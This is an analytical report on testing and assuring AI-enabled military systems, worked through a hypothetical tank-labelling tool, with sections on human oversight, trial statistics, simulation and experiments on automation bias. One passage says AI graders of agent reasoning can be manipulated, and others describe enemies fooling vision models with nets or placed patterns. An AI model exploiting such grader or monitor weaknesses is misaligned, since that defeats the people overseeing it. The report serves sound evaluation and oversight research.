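Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They derive ten narrower claims that an assurance case might support once the methods mature. Three concern specifiability. A team could claim that an agent is fit for one defined role in stated conditions, that assessors can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine, or that software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before the agent carries them out.

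Another three concern stability. Testers would run the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies. They could then recognise a real change, trace its cause and make sure that a correction reaches every part of the memory in time. The last four apply to groups of agents and require testers to measure the assembled group, observe the messages between its members, trace failures to their source and detect behaviour that appears only when the agents are combined.

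Most of these methods are immature. The idea of a defined role comes partly from self-driving cars, whose makers can list the road types, weather and speeds a car is designed for. Nobody can write a comparable list for a battlefield, where the enemy will try to push the agent outside the listed conditions. Developers also use AI models to grade agents' steps, but these graders can be manipulated. In one study the review cites, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

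None of the ten claims concerns whether an operator would stop a bad recommendation. A written rule could prevent the headquarters agent from reassigning the screening unit without an officer's approval, but that only helps if the officer reads the request. Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as an assumption but do not assess it. They explain that it is a property of the operator and system together, and that assessing it requires experiments on people, which their collection of practices did not cover. They add that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on a system too much until its normal performance is known. These limits are reasonable for one study, but they call this the largest gap, and say that until criteria for good supervision exist, the promise of human oversight rests only on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator actually supervises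 the system.

### How an unchanged model can let through four times the errors

Human supervision can greatly affect how many of a system's errors go uncaught. Suppose a model mislabels 10 per cent of targets and a human reviewer checks every label. Suppose also that rested reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, while hurried reviewers catch 20 per cent.

Suppose the model mislabels 100 out of 1,000 targets. Rested reviewers catch 80 of these errors, so 20 get through, or 2 per cent of all targets. Hurried reviewers catch only 20, so 80 get through, or 8 per cent. Four times as many errors reach the guns, although the model is the same and its certificate is still accurate.

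The team's error rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If engineers improved only the model, they would have to cut its error rate from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent to bring the hurried team's rate back to 2 per cent.

Improving the model might also make people worse at catching its errors. Lyell and Coiera (2016), as cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers halve the model's error rate to 5 per cent, and the rested reviewers, now used to good labels, catch only half of the errors. Then 2.5 per cent of all labels are errors that get through, which is more than before the improvement.

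The arithmetic leaves out that real reviewers sometimes reject correct labels, which wastes time and lets targets escape. They also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In good light, a reviewer can easily see that a farm tractor has been mislabelled as a tank, but both the software and the reviewer may fail to recognize a tank under a net. If testers measure reviewers only on easy errors, they will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in the field.

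### Five causes of the gap

Other causes can produce the same rise in errors. If reviewers still catch 80 per cent but the model's error rate climbs from 10 to 40 per cent, wrong labels again get through for 8 per cent of targets. Retraining the model might fix this, but it would do little about errors caused by hurried reviewing. An army that knows only that errors have quadrupled cannot tell which remedy it needs.

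Sometimes only the inputs have changed, for instance because snow has fallen or dust has scratched a drone's lens. Engineers can detect this kind of data drift without involving an operator.

The model itself can change when engineers retrain it or a supplier replaces it. With good version records, a team can detect either change and repeat its tests on the new version. Version records don't include changes that come from an agent's memory, as in the warship scenario.

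Changes in user behaviour don't appear in the video or the version number. Operators may stop checking, as in the example, or lose patience with false alarms and ignore correct warnings too. Some changes come from the unit, for instance when a headquarters gives one person the screens that two people used to watch.

An accurate test result can become irrelevant when the task changes. The army bought the labelling tool to find tanks for the artillery, but a commander might later use it to confirm that there are no civilian cars near a target. The test measured how often the tool finds armoured vehicles, and a tool that finds tanks well may miss many cars, even if the model, the video and the operator are the same as in the test.

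An adversary who adapts also changes the inputs, but deliberately. Snow falls on tanks and trucks alike, whereas an enemy who learns that camouflage nets defeat the software will put them on the tanks first. The average error rate on a random sample therefore tells evaluators little about how the software will perform on cases the enemy chooses.

Separate security and safety reviews can easily miss an attack made through a robot's camera. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a security team that looks for familiar software vulnerabilities and a safety board that confirms the robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both reviews could be correct within their scope, but neither examines whether a misleading pattern placed in front of the camera could make the robot manoeuvre dangerously.

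The causes of failure also affect each other. On the labelling tool's second night, the operator stopped checking partly because the software had marked so many tractors as tanks. A laboratory test on tractors would have found the false boxes, and the operator might have stayed attentive in an exercise with an accurate model. Testers would have needed the tractors and the operator in the same trial to see that the false boxes led the operator to stop checking.

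### Can an assurance case include the operator?

A defender of assurance cases can reply that a well-built case would cover all of this. Haddon-Cave might agree. Despite the criticism of the Nimrod documents, he called safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them under the name "Risk Cases" and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them.

The framework by Kapusta and colleagues, who work at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, considers operators at several stages. Developers have to document how people interact with the AI, how they expect people to use it, and what misuse they foresee. Later assessments may validate performance under realistic operational conditions. After fielding, the programme collects feedback from operators, monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes. A tired operator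 who accepts every box is easy to foresee, so a conscientious team would deal with the problem before a test exposed it.

An assurance case can include evidence about operators, but the framework does not require it. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the test methods, performance criteria and division of responsibilities to each organisation. Their main claim covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope". A team could define that scope as use by alert, fully trained operators, and then write a sound argument about conditions that are rare in a gun battery at night. Kapusta and colleagues also expect teams to reuse existing safety and security documents, which saves time, but those documents contain evidence about operators only if someone has already collected it.

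Pentagon purchasing rules might not fill the gap either. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical programme, "Targeting AI", through the planning stage of the department's process for buying software. They rated the guidance on testing AI as explicit, but only if the programme office also found and used supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The guidance on human oversight was rated only partial because it covers accountability and intended use but sets no review point or standard criteria for judging whether oversight is adequate. One analyst made all the ratings, and the study assessed documents, not real programmes.

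The ratings fit a complaint in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025). Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, writes that AI programmes can pass most decision reviews without meaningful input from operators. He wants Congress to require an assessment of whether operators trust a system before it enters production. But crews can trust a bad tool, so some of his other questions are more useful, such as whether the tool works over a poor connection, reduces the operator's mental load and fails gracefully.

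An assurance case that included the operator would need a claim that a test could disprove. For the labelling tool, the claim might be that crews on their second night, while answering two other radios, pass on wrong labels for no more than 2 per cent of targets. Testers could plant known errors among the tool's labels and count how many of them ordinary crews catch in those conditions. They would also record how many correct labels the crews reject and how long each decision takes.

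The case would also have to show that catching an error changes the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes the architecture of human oversight (its components) from the process (how information flows between them so that people can monitor and intervene). A team can document the architecture with a diagram, but to show that the process works, testers have to watch an operator reject a label, then check that the rejection reached the guns before they fired.

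The team then has to argue that other crews, facing a real enemy, will do about as well as the crews in the test. *Assurance 2.0* suggests writing a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Here somebody would argue as strongly as possible that crews will not catch the errors, using the worst results from the trial and whatever the opposing soldiers learned about fooling the tool. If the team cannot answer the countercase, the army can limit the tool to conditions in which crews did well, change the tool, or field it with the risk stated openly.

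Even a good case of this kind goes out of date. Richard and colleagues propose giving evidence expiry conditions and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the labelling tool, the results on crews might expire when a new model arrives, when each operator handles more targets than in the trial, or when the army shortens the training. Between trials, the owner could have a second analyst recheck a sample of the labels that crews approved.

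## How an operational test of an AI system is designed

An assurance case for the hypothetical labelling tool might claim that crews on their second night pass on wrong labels for no more than 2 per cent of targets. To test that claim, planners have to choose the crews, the terrain, the opposing force and the number of trials, and decide which results would count against the tool. They should make these decisions before the first trial, because people who have already seen the results can usually find a way to interpret them as a pass.

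### Mission and users

The plan starts with the artillery battery's task, which is to hit armoured vehicles before they move, without hitting anything else. Each trial therefore runs from the drone's launch until the guns fire or the crew decides not to fire. Ending the trial when the label appears on the screen would only repeat the developmental test outdoors.

Speakers who briefed the National Academies committee for *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) repeatedly stressed that test requirements should reflect what operators need, not only what developers and testers want. They also acknowledged that such requirements are hard to write for software that can change with every update. The committee also warned that very narrow requirements could lead testers to discard a system that performs better than expected but misses one specification.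 For example, they might reject a labelling tool that takes three seconds instead of two but finds twice as many tanks.

The test crews should be ordinary crews with ordinary training, but this can conflict with good engineering. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends having operators practise on simulators and help train the model while engineers are still designing the system. Those operators will know where the tool is weak, so they can give good advice but no longer represent ordinary crews in a test.

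Planners also need a comparison. If a battery with the tool hits 60 per cent of the tanks, they can't tell whether the tool helped unless a similar battery has tried without it. One solution is for every crew to do the mission with and without the tool, on different ground each time so that they can't remember where the tanks were. Half the crews use the tool first and half use it second, so that practice doesn't favour either method.

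### The operating envelope and the factors to vary

Next the planners define the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the army expects to show that the tool works. Engineers can reasonably assume that a gun barrel that works at 0°C and at 40°C will also work at 20°C. Such inferences are harder to make about AI models. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. Most models are fixed calculations that give the same answer to the same image, as the National Academies committee explains, but noise, gaps and sensor faults in field data can cause strange and abrupt failures.

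The test plan should include runs well inside the system's operating envelope, at its edges and some way outside it. The runs outside it show whether the crew notices that the tool has stopped working.

Suppose the planners choose four factors: how the enemy hides the tanks, the light, the radio link and how long the crew has been on duty. Each has three settings, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Few armies would pay for 81 field runs, let alone repeat each one, but nine runs are enough to try every pair of settings together:

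| Run | Tanks | Light | Radio link | Crew's time on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the open | Day | Clear | 2 hours |
| 2 | In the open | Dusk | Intermittent | 12 hours |
| 3 | In the open | Night | Jammed | 24 hours |
| 4 | Under nets | Day | Intermittent | 24 hours |
| 5 | Under nets | Dusk | Jammed | 2 hours |
| 6 | Under nets | Night | Clear | 12 hours |
| 7 | Among trucks | Day | Jammed | 12 hours |
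| 8 | Among trucks | Dusk | Clear | 24 hours |
| 9 | Among trucks | Night | Intermittent | 2 hours |

The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of settings, 54 in all. Each run includes six of these combinations, one from each pair, so nine well-chosen runs can include all 54 exactly once.

But these nine runs include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. One missing combination is nets at night with a crew that has been on duty for 24 hours, which is close to the situation in which the invented tool failed. The table has nets at night only in run 6, where the crew is halfway through its shift. Planners who suspect that a particular combination causes failures should add a run to test it.

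Testers also can't tell from the nine runs what caused a failure. If run 6 goes badly, the reason might be nets at night, nets with a 12-hour crew, darkness alone or bad luck. The Department of Defense's test manual for AI recommends combinatorial testing, among other methods, and defines it as an attempt to test all possible interactions. Covering only the pairs takes far fewer runs and is a good way to find problems, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they occur.

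An adaptive enemy doesn't fit in the table, so the plan should set aside some runs in which the opposing soldiers are free to act as they choose, using what they have learned about the tool.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose every trial succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly want this chance to be no more than 5 per cent before they conclude that the failure rate is below *p*. The number of trials they need is then

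*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testers call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the system's failure rate is below *p*. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by *p*, so demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

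The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and field trials rarely are. If a drone flies one sortie and its crew examines ten vehicles, all ten trials share the same weather, lens, enemy and crew. When one goes wrong, the others are more likely to go wrong too. Statisticians express this as a correlation, which is 0 if the trials in a sortie have nothing in common and 1 if they all turn out alike. With *m* trials in each sortie and a correlation of *r*, the number of trials is worth only

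total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Take 300 trials in 30 sorties of ten, with a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 trials are worth about 81 independent ones. Without any failures, 300 independent trials would have ruled out a failure rate of 1 per cent, whereas 81 rule out only about 3.6 per cent. (This is an approximation, but a reasonable one for planning.)

Adding more trials to the same sorties provides little extra information. If each of the 30 crews examined 100 vehicles instead of ten, the 3,000 trials would provide only as much information as about 98 independent ones. The army would learn far more by flying more sorties with different crews on different days. A report that gives the number of images or vehicles but not the number of sorties can make a small test look very large.

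Planners also have to estimate the correlation, usually from an earlier test. A test with no failures gives no information about whether failures cluster.

Because field trials are expensive, testers also want to use some of the results from developmental testing. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), written for the Pentagon's test office, describes how to do this with Bayesian statistics. Testers express what they already know as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the new data. If the system or its surroundings have changed since the earlier test, they give the older data less weight. The researchers compared several versions of the method on reliability data from the Stryker armoured vehicle. Combining the data helped, but the results depended on careful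 and justifiable assumptions.

The weight given to developmental trials can double the estimated failure rate from the same data. Suppose the labelling tool failed in 10 of 200 developmental trials and in 6 of 30 field trials. Counting all the trials equally gives 16 failures in 230, or 7 per cent. If testers count ten developmental trials as one field trial, they get 7 failures in 50, or 14 per cent. Testers should therefore choose the weight before the field test and also report the field results separately.

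### The independent test dataset

Before taking the tool to the field, testers run the model on the independent dataset, withheld from the developer. The Department of Defense requires this dataset to draw on existing scenarios, such as those it uses for defence planning, and to allow for erroneous inputs. The programme manager appoints a trusted agent, who works with the testers to maintain the test data. The dataset has to grow over time because a developer who learns which images the model got wrong can tune the next version to them, and those images are then no longer independent.

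Testers should keep whole sorties out of the training data, not just individual frames. Two frames taken a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model is effectively being tested on an image it was trained on.

Testers usually report two figures for a tool that identifies tanks. Recall is the share of real tanks that the tool labels as tanks. Precision is the share of its "tank" labels that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how many other vehicles are present, which is easy to overlook when putting a dataset together.

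Suppose the tool labels 90 per cent of tanks correctly and mistakes 5 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In a dataset with 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it marks 450 real tanks and 25 false ones, so its precision is 95 per cent. In a farming district with 100 tanks and 5,000 other vehicles, the same tool marks 90 real tanks and 250 false ones. Its precision is now 26 per cent, so about three in four of the boxes an operator sees are wrong. Precision fell because tanks make up a much smaller share of vehicles in the district than in the test data, not because the model got worse.

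The test must also use the version of the model that the crew will use. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, and the Department of Defense asks testers to consider how compression or conversion affects the result. Testers of the labelling tool should therefore use the version on the army's laptop rather than the one on the company's servers.

### Live and simulated runs

A test run can be live, virtual or constructive. In a live run, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as a crew does when it watches computer-generated drone video. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated as well. Live-virtual-constructive testing combines all three. For example, a real crew might follow four real tanks on a training area while a computer adds forty simulated tanks to the crew's screen and a simulated headquarters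 sends the crew orders.

Simulation lets testers stage events that are rare, dangerous or expensive, and repeat them exactly. Some constructive simulations run much faster than real time and can cover thousands of combinations overnight, but some autonomous systems have decision software that works properly only at normal speed. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook covers machines that act physically, but not decision aids like the labelling tool. It recommends putting the system's actual software into the simulation where practical. It also states a preference for government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's interests.

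To validate a simulation, testers compare its results with those of physical tests. They might use the simulator to recreate 40 live encounters with tanks under nets, matching the distance, light and angle. If the tool found 12 of the 40 real tanks but finds 27 of the simulated ones, the simulated nets are too easy to see through. Programmers can then improve the nets, but testers should check the new version against different live encounters, because a match with the first 40 would show only that the programmers had reproduced those.

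A simulator may be valid for one purpose and not for another. Its images may be realistic enough to test the model, while its comfortable chair and quiet room make it useless for studying a tired crew. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the "reality gap", and running the simulation more often doesn't narrow it. If the simulated camouflage nets are unrealistic, for example, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error the nets introduce.

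For these reasons, the Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Simulation can also help testers choose live runs by predicting which would reduce their uncertainty most.

### Measuring the operators

The Department of Defense admits that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. Testers can still measure several things directly relevant to whether a crew actually supervises the tool.

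Workload is the most familiar measure. Testers often ask operators to rate it, but the ratings depend on who is answering. Scielzo, who measured workload at the Valiant Shield exercise in 2026, told U.S. Indo-Pacific Command that some troops insist they are fine at their breaking point, while others exaggerate minor stress. Scielzo's team used objective measures that record workload every second without interrupting anyone. At Valiant Shield, performance rose along with workload, so a high workload isn't necessarily a bad sign. Testers therefore need to record both workload and results.

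The time per decision is easy to log, and the slowest and fastest decisions are more informative than the average. An operator who approves labels in under a second probably has no time to look at the picture. If a decision is very slow, the tank may be gone by the time the guns are ready.

Reliance is harder to measure, because the acceptance rate alone is almost meaningless. Suppose two operators each see 1,000 labels, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

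| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 860 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 910 |
| Operator B | 820 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 910 |

Operators A and B both accept 91 per cent of the AI system's vehicle labels, but B accepts 90 wrong labels to A's 50 and rejects twice as many correct ones. Testers can detect this difference only if they know the true identity of every vehicle and report separately how often each operator accepts correct and wrong labels.

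The system may rarely make errors during a test, so testers plant some. They might relabel a tractor as a tank, or delete the box marking a real tank to see whether the crew finds it unaided. The crew counts as recovering from an error only if it spots the error before the guns fire.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones in kind and frequency. If every fifth label is absurd, the crew will soon check all of them and look much more careful than it would be with a tool that is usually right. However, keeping the errors rare makes the test longer. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a crew has to judge about 600 labels to meet 30 errors. If it catches 24 of them, the measured catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 92 per cent, and allowing for clustering would widen it.

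### How testers add stress, and where they must stop

Testers can study a tired crew by scheduling runs at the end of a normal field shift. They can raise the tempo by sending more targets per hour and more calls on the other radios. Trying several tempos can help the army find the point at which crews stop catching errors and set a limit below it. Engineers can jam the drone's link or cut it without warning, and the opposing soldiers can use nets, decoys and civilian-looking trucks.

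Each kind of stress creates a different danger. In runs with planted errors, the guns should fire simulated rounds instead of live ammunition, and a safety officer who knows the true positions should watch. Strong jamming can reach airliners and ambulances outside the training area, so testers may have to limit its power or have software drop the video instead. This is safer, but it removes some of the confusion a crew feels when it can't tell jamming from a broken radio.

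Tired soldiers shouldn't drive or handle explosives, and a medic needs the authority to stop the run. Consent is hard to ensure because a private may not feel free to refuse something a colonel has organised. If testers reveal when they will plant errors, the crew will look for them, but revealing nothing would deceive their own soldiers. A fair compromise is to tell the crew beforehand that equipment may give false information during the test, and to explain afterwards exactly what happened.

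Testers can reproduce the long hours and broken communications links of war, but they cannot ethically make a crew fear for their lives, so results for operators always need some extrapolation. Testers must also partly guess how the enemy will behave. The Department of Defense cautions that assumptions about an adversary may be wrong, and that repeated attack scenarios wear out the equipment.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

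The claim about second-night crews sets a limit of 2 per cent. The simplest pass criterion is no wrong labels passed on in 149 independent trials. With ten trials per sortie and a correlation of 0.3 between trials in the same sortie, the battery would need about 56 sorties, all with crews on their second night.

A good system can easily fail this criterion. A crew with a true error rate of 1 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 149 trials without an error. If the planners allow one error, they need 236 trials to keep 95 per cent confidence, and the good crew's chance of passing rises to 32 per cent. Allowing more errors and running more trials improves its chances further. Planners have to decide how much extra testing to pay for to avoid rejecting a good tool, as well as how much risk of accepting a bad one they will take.

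Passing the tool whenever the measured error rate is below 2 per cent is far too lenient in a small test. A crew whose true error rate is 8 per cent has a 19 per cent chance of completing 20 trials without an error, in which case the tool would pass.

An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. The tool might do very well in daylight and badly under nets at night, and still pass overall because most runs were in daylight. The plan should list the conditions that are important enough to have their own limit, and provide enough trials in each. If money runs out before those trials are finished, the army can approve the tool only for the conditions it has tested.

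The criteria should also cover mission results. Crews could meet the 2 per cent limit by rejecting nearly every label, but the guns would then hit very little. So the plan should also require batteries with the tool to hit more tanks, or hit them sooner, than batteries without it.

### Retesting and monitoring after fielding

Testing can't finish before fielding because ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes almost 3,000 independent trials, more than most field tests could include. A busy force may use a tool that often in a week. The Department of Defense acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many failures with serious consequences are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring through data logs and user feedback, and regular tests in which a dedicated team tries to make the fielded system fail. These measures take staff and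 money, can disrupt operations, and create a store of data that an enemy would like to steal.

The test plan should specify which changes to the system require a new test and how large that test should be. If the army halves the number of operators, it can keep the model's scores but must repeat the crew trials. A new camera affects both sets of results. The National Academies committee expects testers to repeat their earlier tests after a model is retrained. It notes that more data usually improve a model but can damage it if they are corrupt or an enemy has tampered with them.

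After retraining, testers need to check more than the overall score, because a model can keep the same score while making different errors. Suppose the old and new models each mislabel 70 of the same 1,000 vehicles, but only 20 of the errors are the same. The new model then makes 50 errors that the crews have never seen. The crews may know to distrust the old model on tractors, but not that the new one confuses tanks with combine harvesters. Testers can find such cases by running both models on the same images and examining those the models label differently.

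Between tests, software can look for data drift by comparing recent images with those from the test, for instance in brightness, vehicle size or the share of objects labelled as tanks. It is hard to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. If the software checks 20 measures each day, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the unit will get about one false alarm a day. People soon start to ignore alarms that are false this often.

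Auditing the operators' decisions raises the same difficulty. Suppose an analyst rechecks 100 randomly chosen labels each week and raises an alarm if six or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 2 per cent, the analyst will raise a false alarm about one week in 65. If it rises to 8 per cent, the analyst will raise the alarm in about four weeks out of five. These figures again assume independent labels. The analyst also needs better information than the operator had, such as later pictures of the target, because an analyst who looks at the same blurred frame may repeat the operator's mistake.

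### The evaluation harness that the Pentagon sought in 2026

Repeating all these checks by hand for every new model would be slow. On 11 March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to AI models, runs them through evaluations and measures them against benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The programme was called MYSTIC DEPOT, and companies had until 24 March to respond.

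The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) had already built a prototype test framework for the Pentagon's test office and tried it on language models and on models that process radio signals. The center recommended that later work distinguish more clearly between testing a model and testing a larger system that contains one.

Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the Defense Innovation Unit, in its 2026 request, wanted to know whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". This is a stricter test than whether the AI is accurate. If a crew using an AI labelling tool does better than the crew alone but worse than the tool alone, the crew is making some of the tool's good answers worse. If the team does worse than the crew alone, the army shouldn't issue the tool for that mission.

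The harness also had to simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) lists further requirements, including automated attacks on the models, continuous monitoring, and operation on networks with no outside connection. The buyers wanted benchmarks that developers couldn't easily game and didn't want any supplier to have a built-in advantage.

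CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that benchmarking studies related to language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. It argued that the Pentagon still needed many more benchmarks designed for its own uses and for the chaos of war.

A harness of this kind could make testing much faster. Officials could compare a new model with the old one within days, on the same tasks and with the same broken network, which would help an army that wants to deploy models within a month of their release. Stress on machines is easier to simulate than stress on operators, because software can repeat the same dropped connection a hundred times but can't deprive a person of sleep.

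The choice of test participants also matters. According to DefenseScoop, the harness would let subject-matter experts assess workload, usability and mission performance for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Experts are useful for judging whether an answer is correct. But if an experienced analyst rates the labelling tool's workload as acceptable, that doesn't show that a 20-year-old gunner can manage it at four in the morning. The army would still have to test the tool with gunners.

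## Controlled experiments on operators using AI advice

Psychologists and political scientists also plant errors in AI advice, in experiments that are simpler and cheaper than field trials. They ask people to make a military decision with this advice and count the mistakes. Participants can accept wrong advice, as automation bias leads them to do, or reject correct advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

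### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more in which they gave an answer, usually received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and sometimes as still undergoing testing.

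Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. However, the sample included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

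These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily advice sways unskilled people than of how well a trained operator supervises a tool.

### The same task at West Point

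Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). The totals of 516 and 1,592 include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12 per cent) and civilians 18 per cent (15 to 21 per cent), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

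The cadets did better, but military training may not be the reason. They did the task three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become far more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. They also identified aircraft correctly in 77 per cent of practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

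The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. They counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers analysed 516, which suggests that they included rounds in which the cadet and the AI had agreed from the start, and so counted cadets who were right all along as averse to the algorithm.

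Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were informative. Officers who have learned to trust tested systems depend on testers to run the right tests.

### Decisions to shoot or strike

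Civilians deferred much more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials.

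The robot had told all participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the laboratory still reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72 per cent for first answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

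The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as much to a stranger. They also could not check the robot's claim, because the symbol had disappeared. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident in them (49 on a scale of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs).

Labels imitating those of an AI system made no statistically significant difference to whether Australian officer cadets made the correct choice about shooting when they could also see the evidence themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. Each cadet controlled a simulated gun and decided in 12 clips whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had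 wrong labels and some had none.

The cadets had room to improve. In one series of clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and the published estimates for the sharper video imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and about 29 per cent with the camera. They often shot people holding cameras, and correct labels did not measurably reduce this. The experimenters had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard all the labels. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the same clips, the 95 per cent interval for correct labels runs from odds of a right decision about a third lower than average to about 50 per cent higher.

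The largest experiments with military personnel are Israeli. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 people on a replica of an AI system used in military targeting, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

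These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends without scrutiny, as some press reports said officers in Gaza did within seconds. But experimenters can't tell from an overall approval rate, like the overall acceptance rate for the labelling tool, whether people are catching bad recommendations. They have to compare how often people approve good recommendations with how often they approve bad ones.

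### Fatigue

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with tired operators in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They analysed results from 36 active-duty personnel, all formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats, who stayed awake for about 24 hours. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The software's error rate is secret, but it matches that of systems in service and stayed the same throughout.

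| Session with the software | Wrong cues accepted | Correct cues rejected | Targets found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested (7 am or 6 pm) | 27% | 22% | 79% | 103 minutes |
| About half past midnight | 21% | 17% | 81% | 84 minutes |
| 7 am the next day | 23% | 19% | 78% | 73 minutes |

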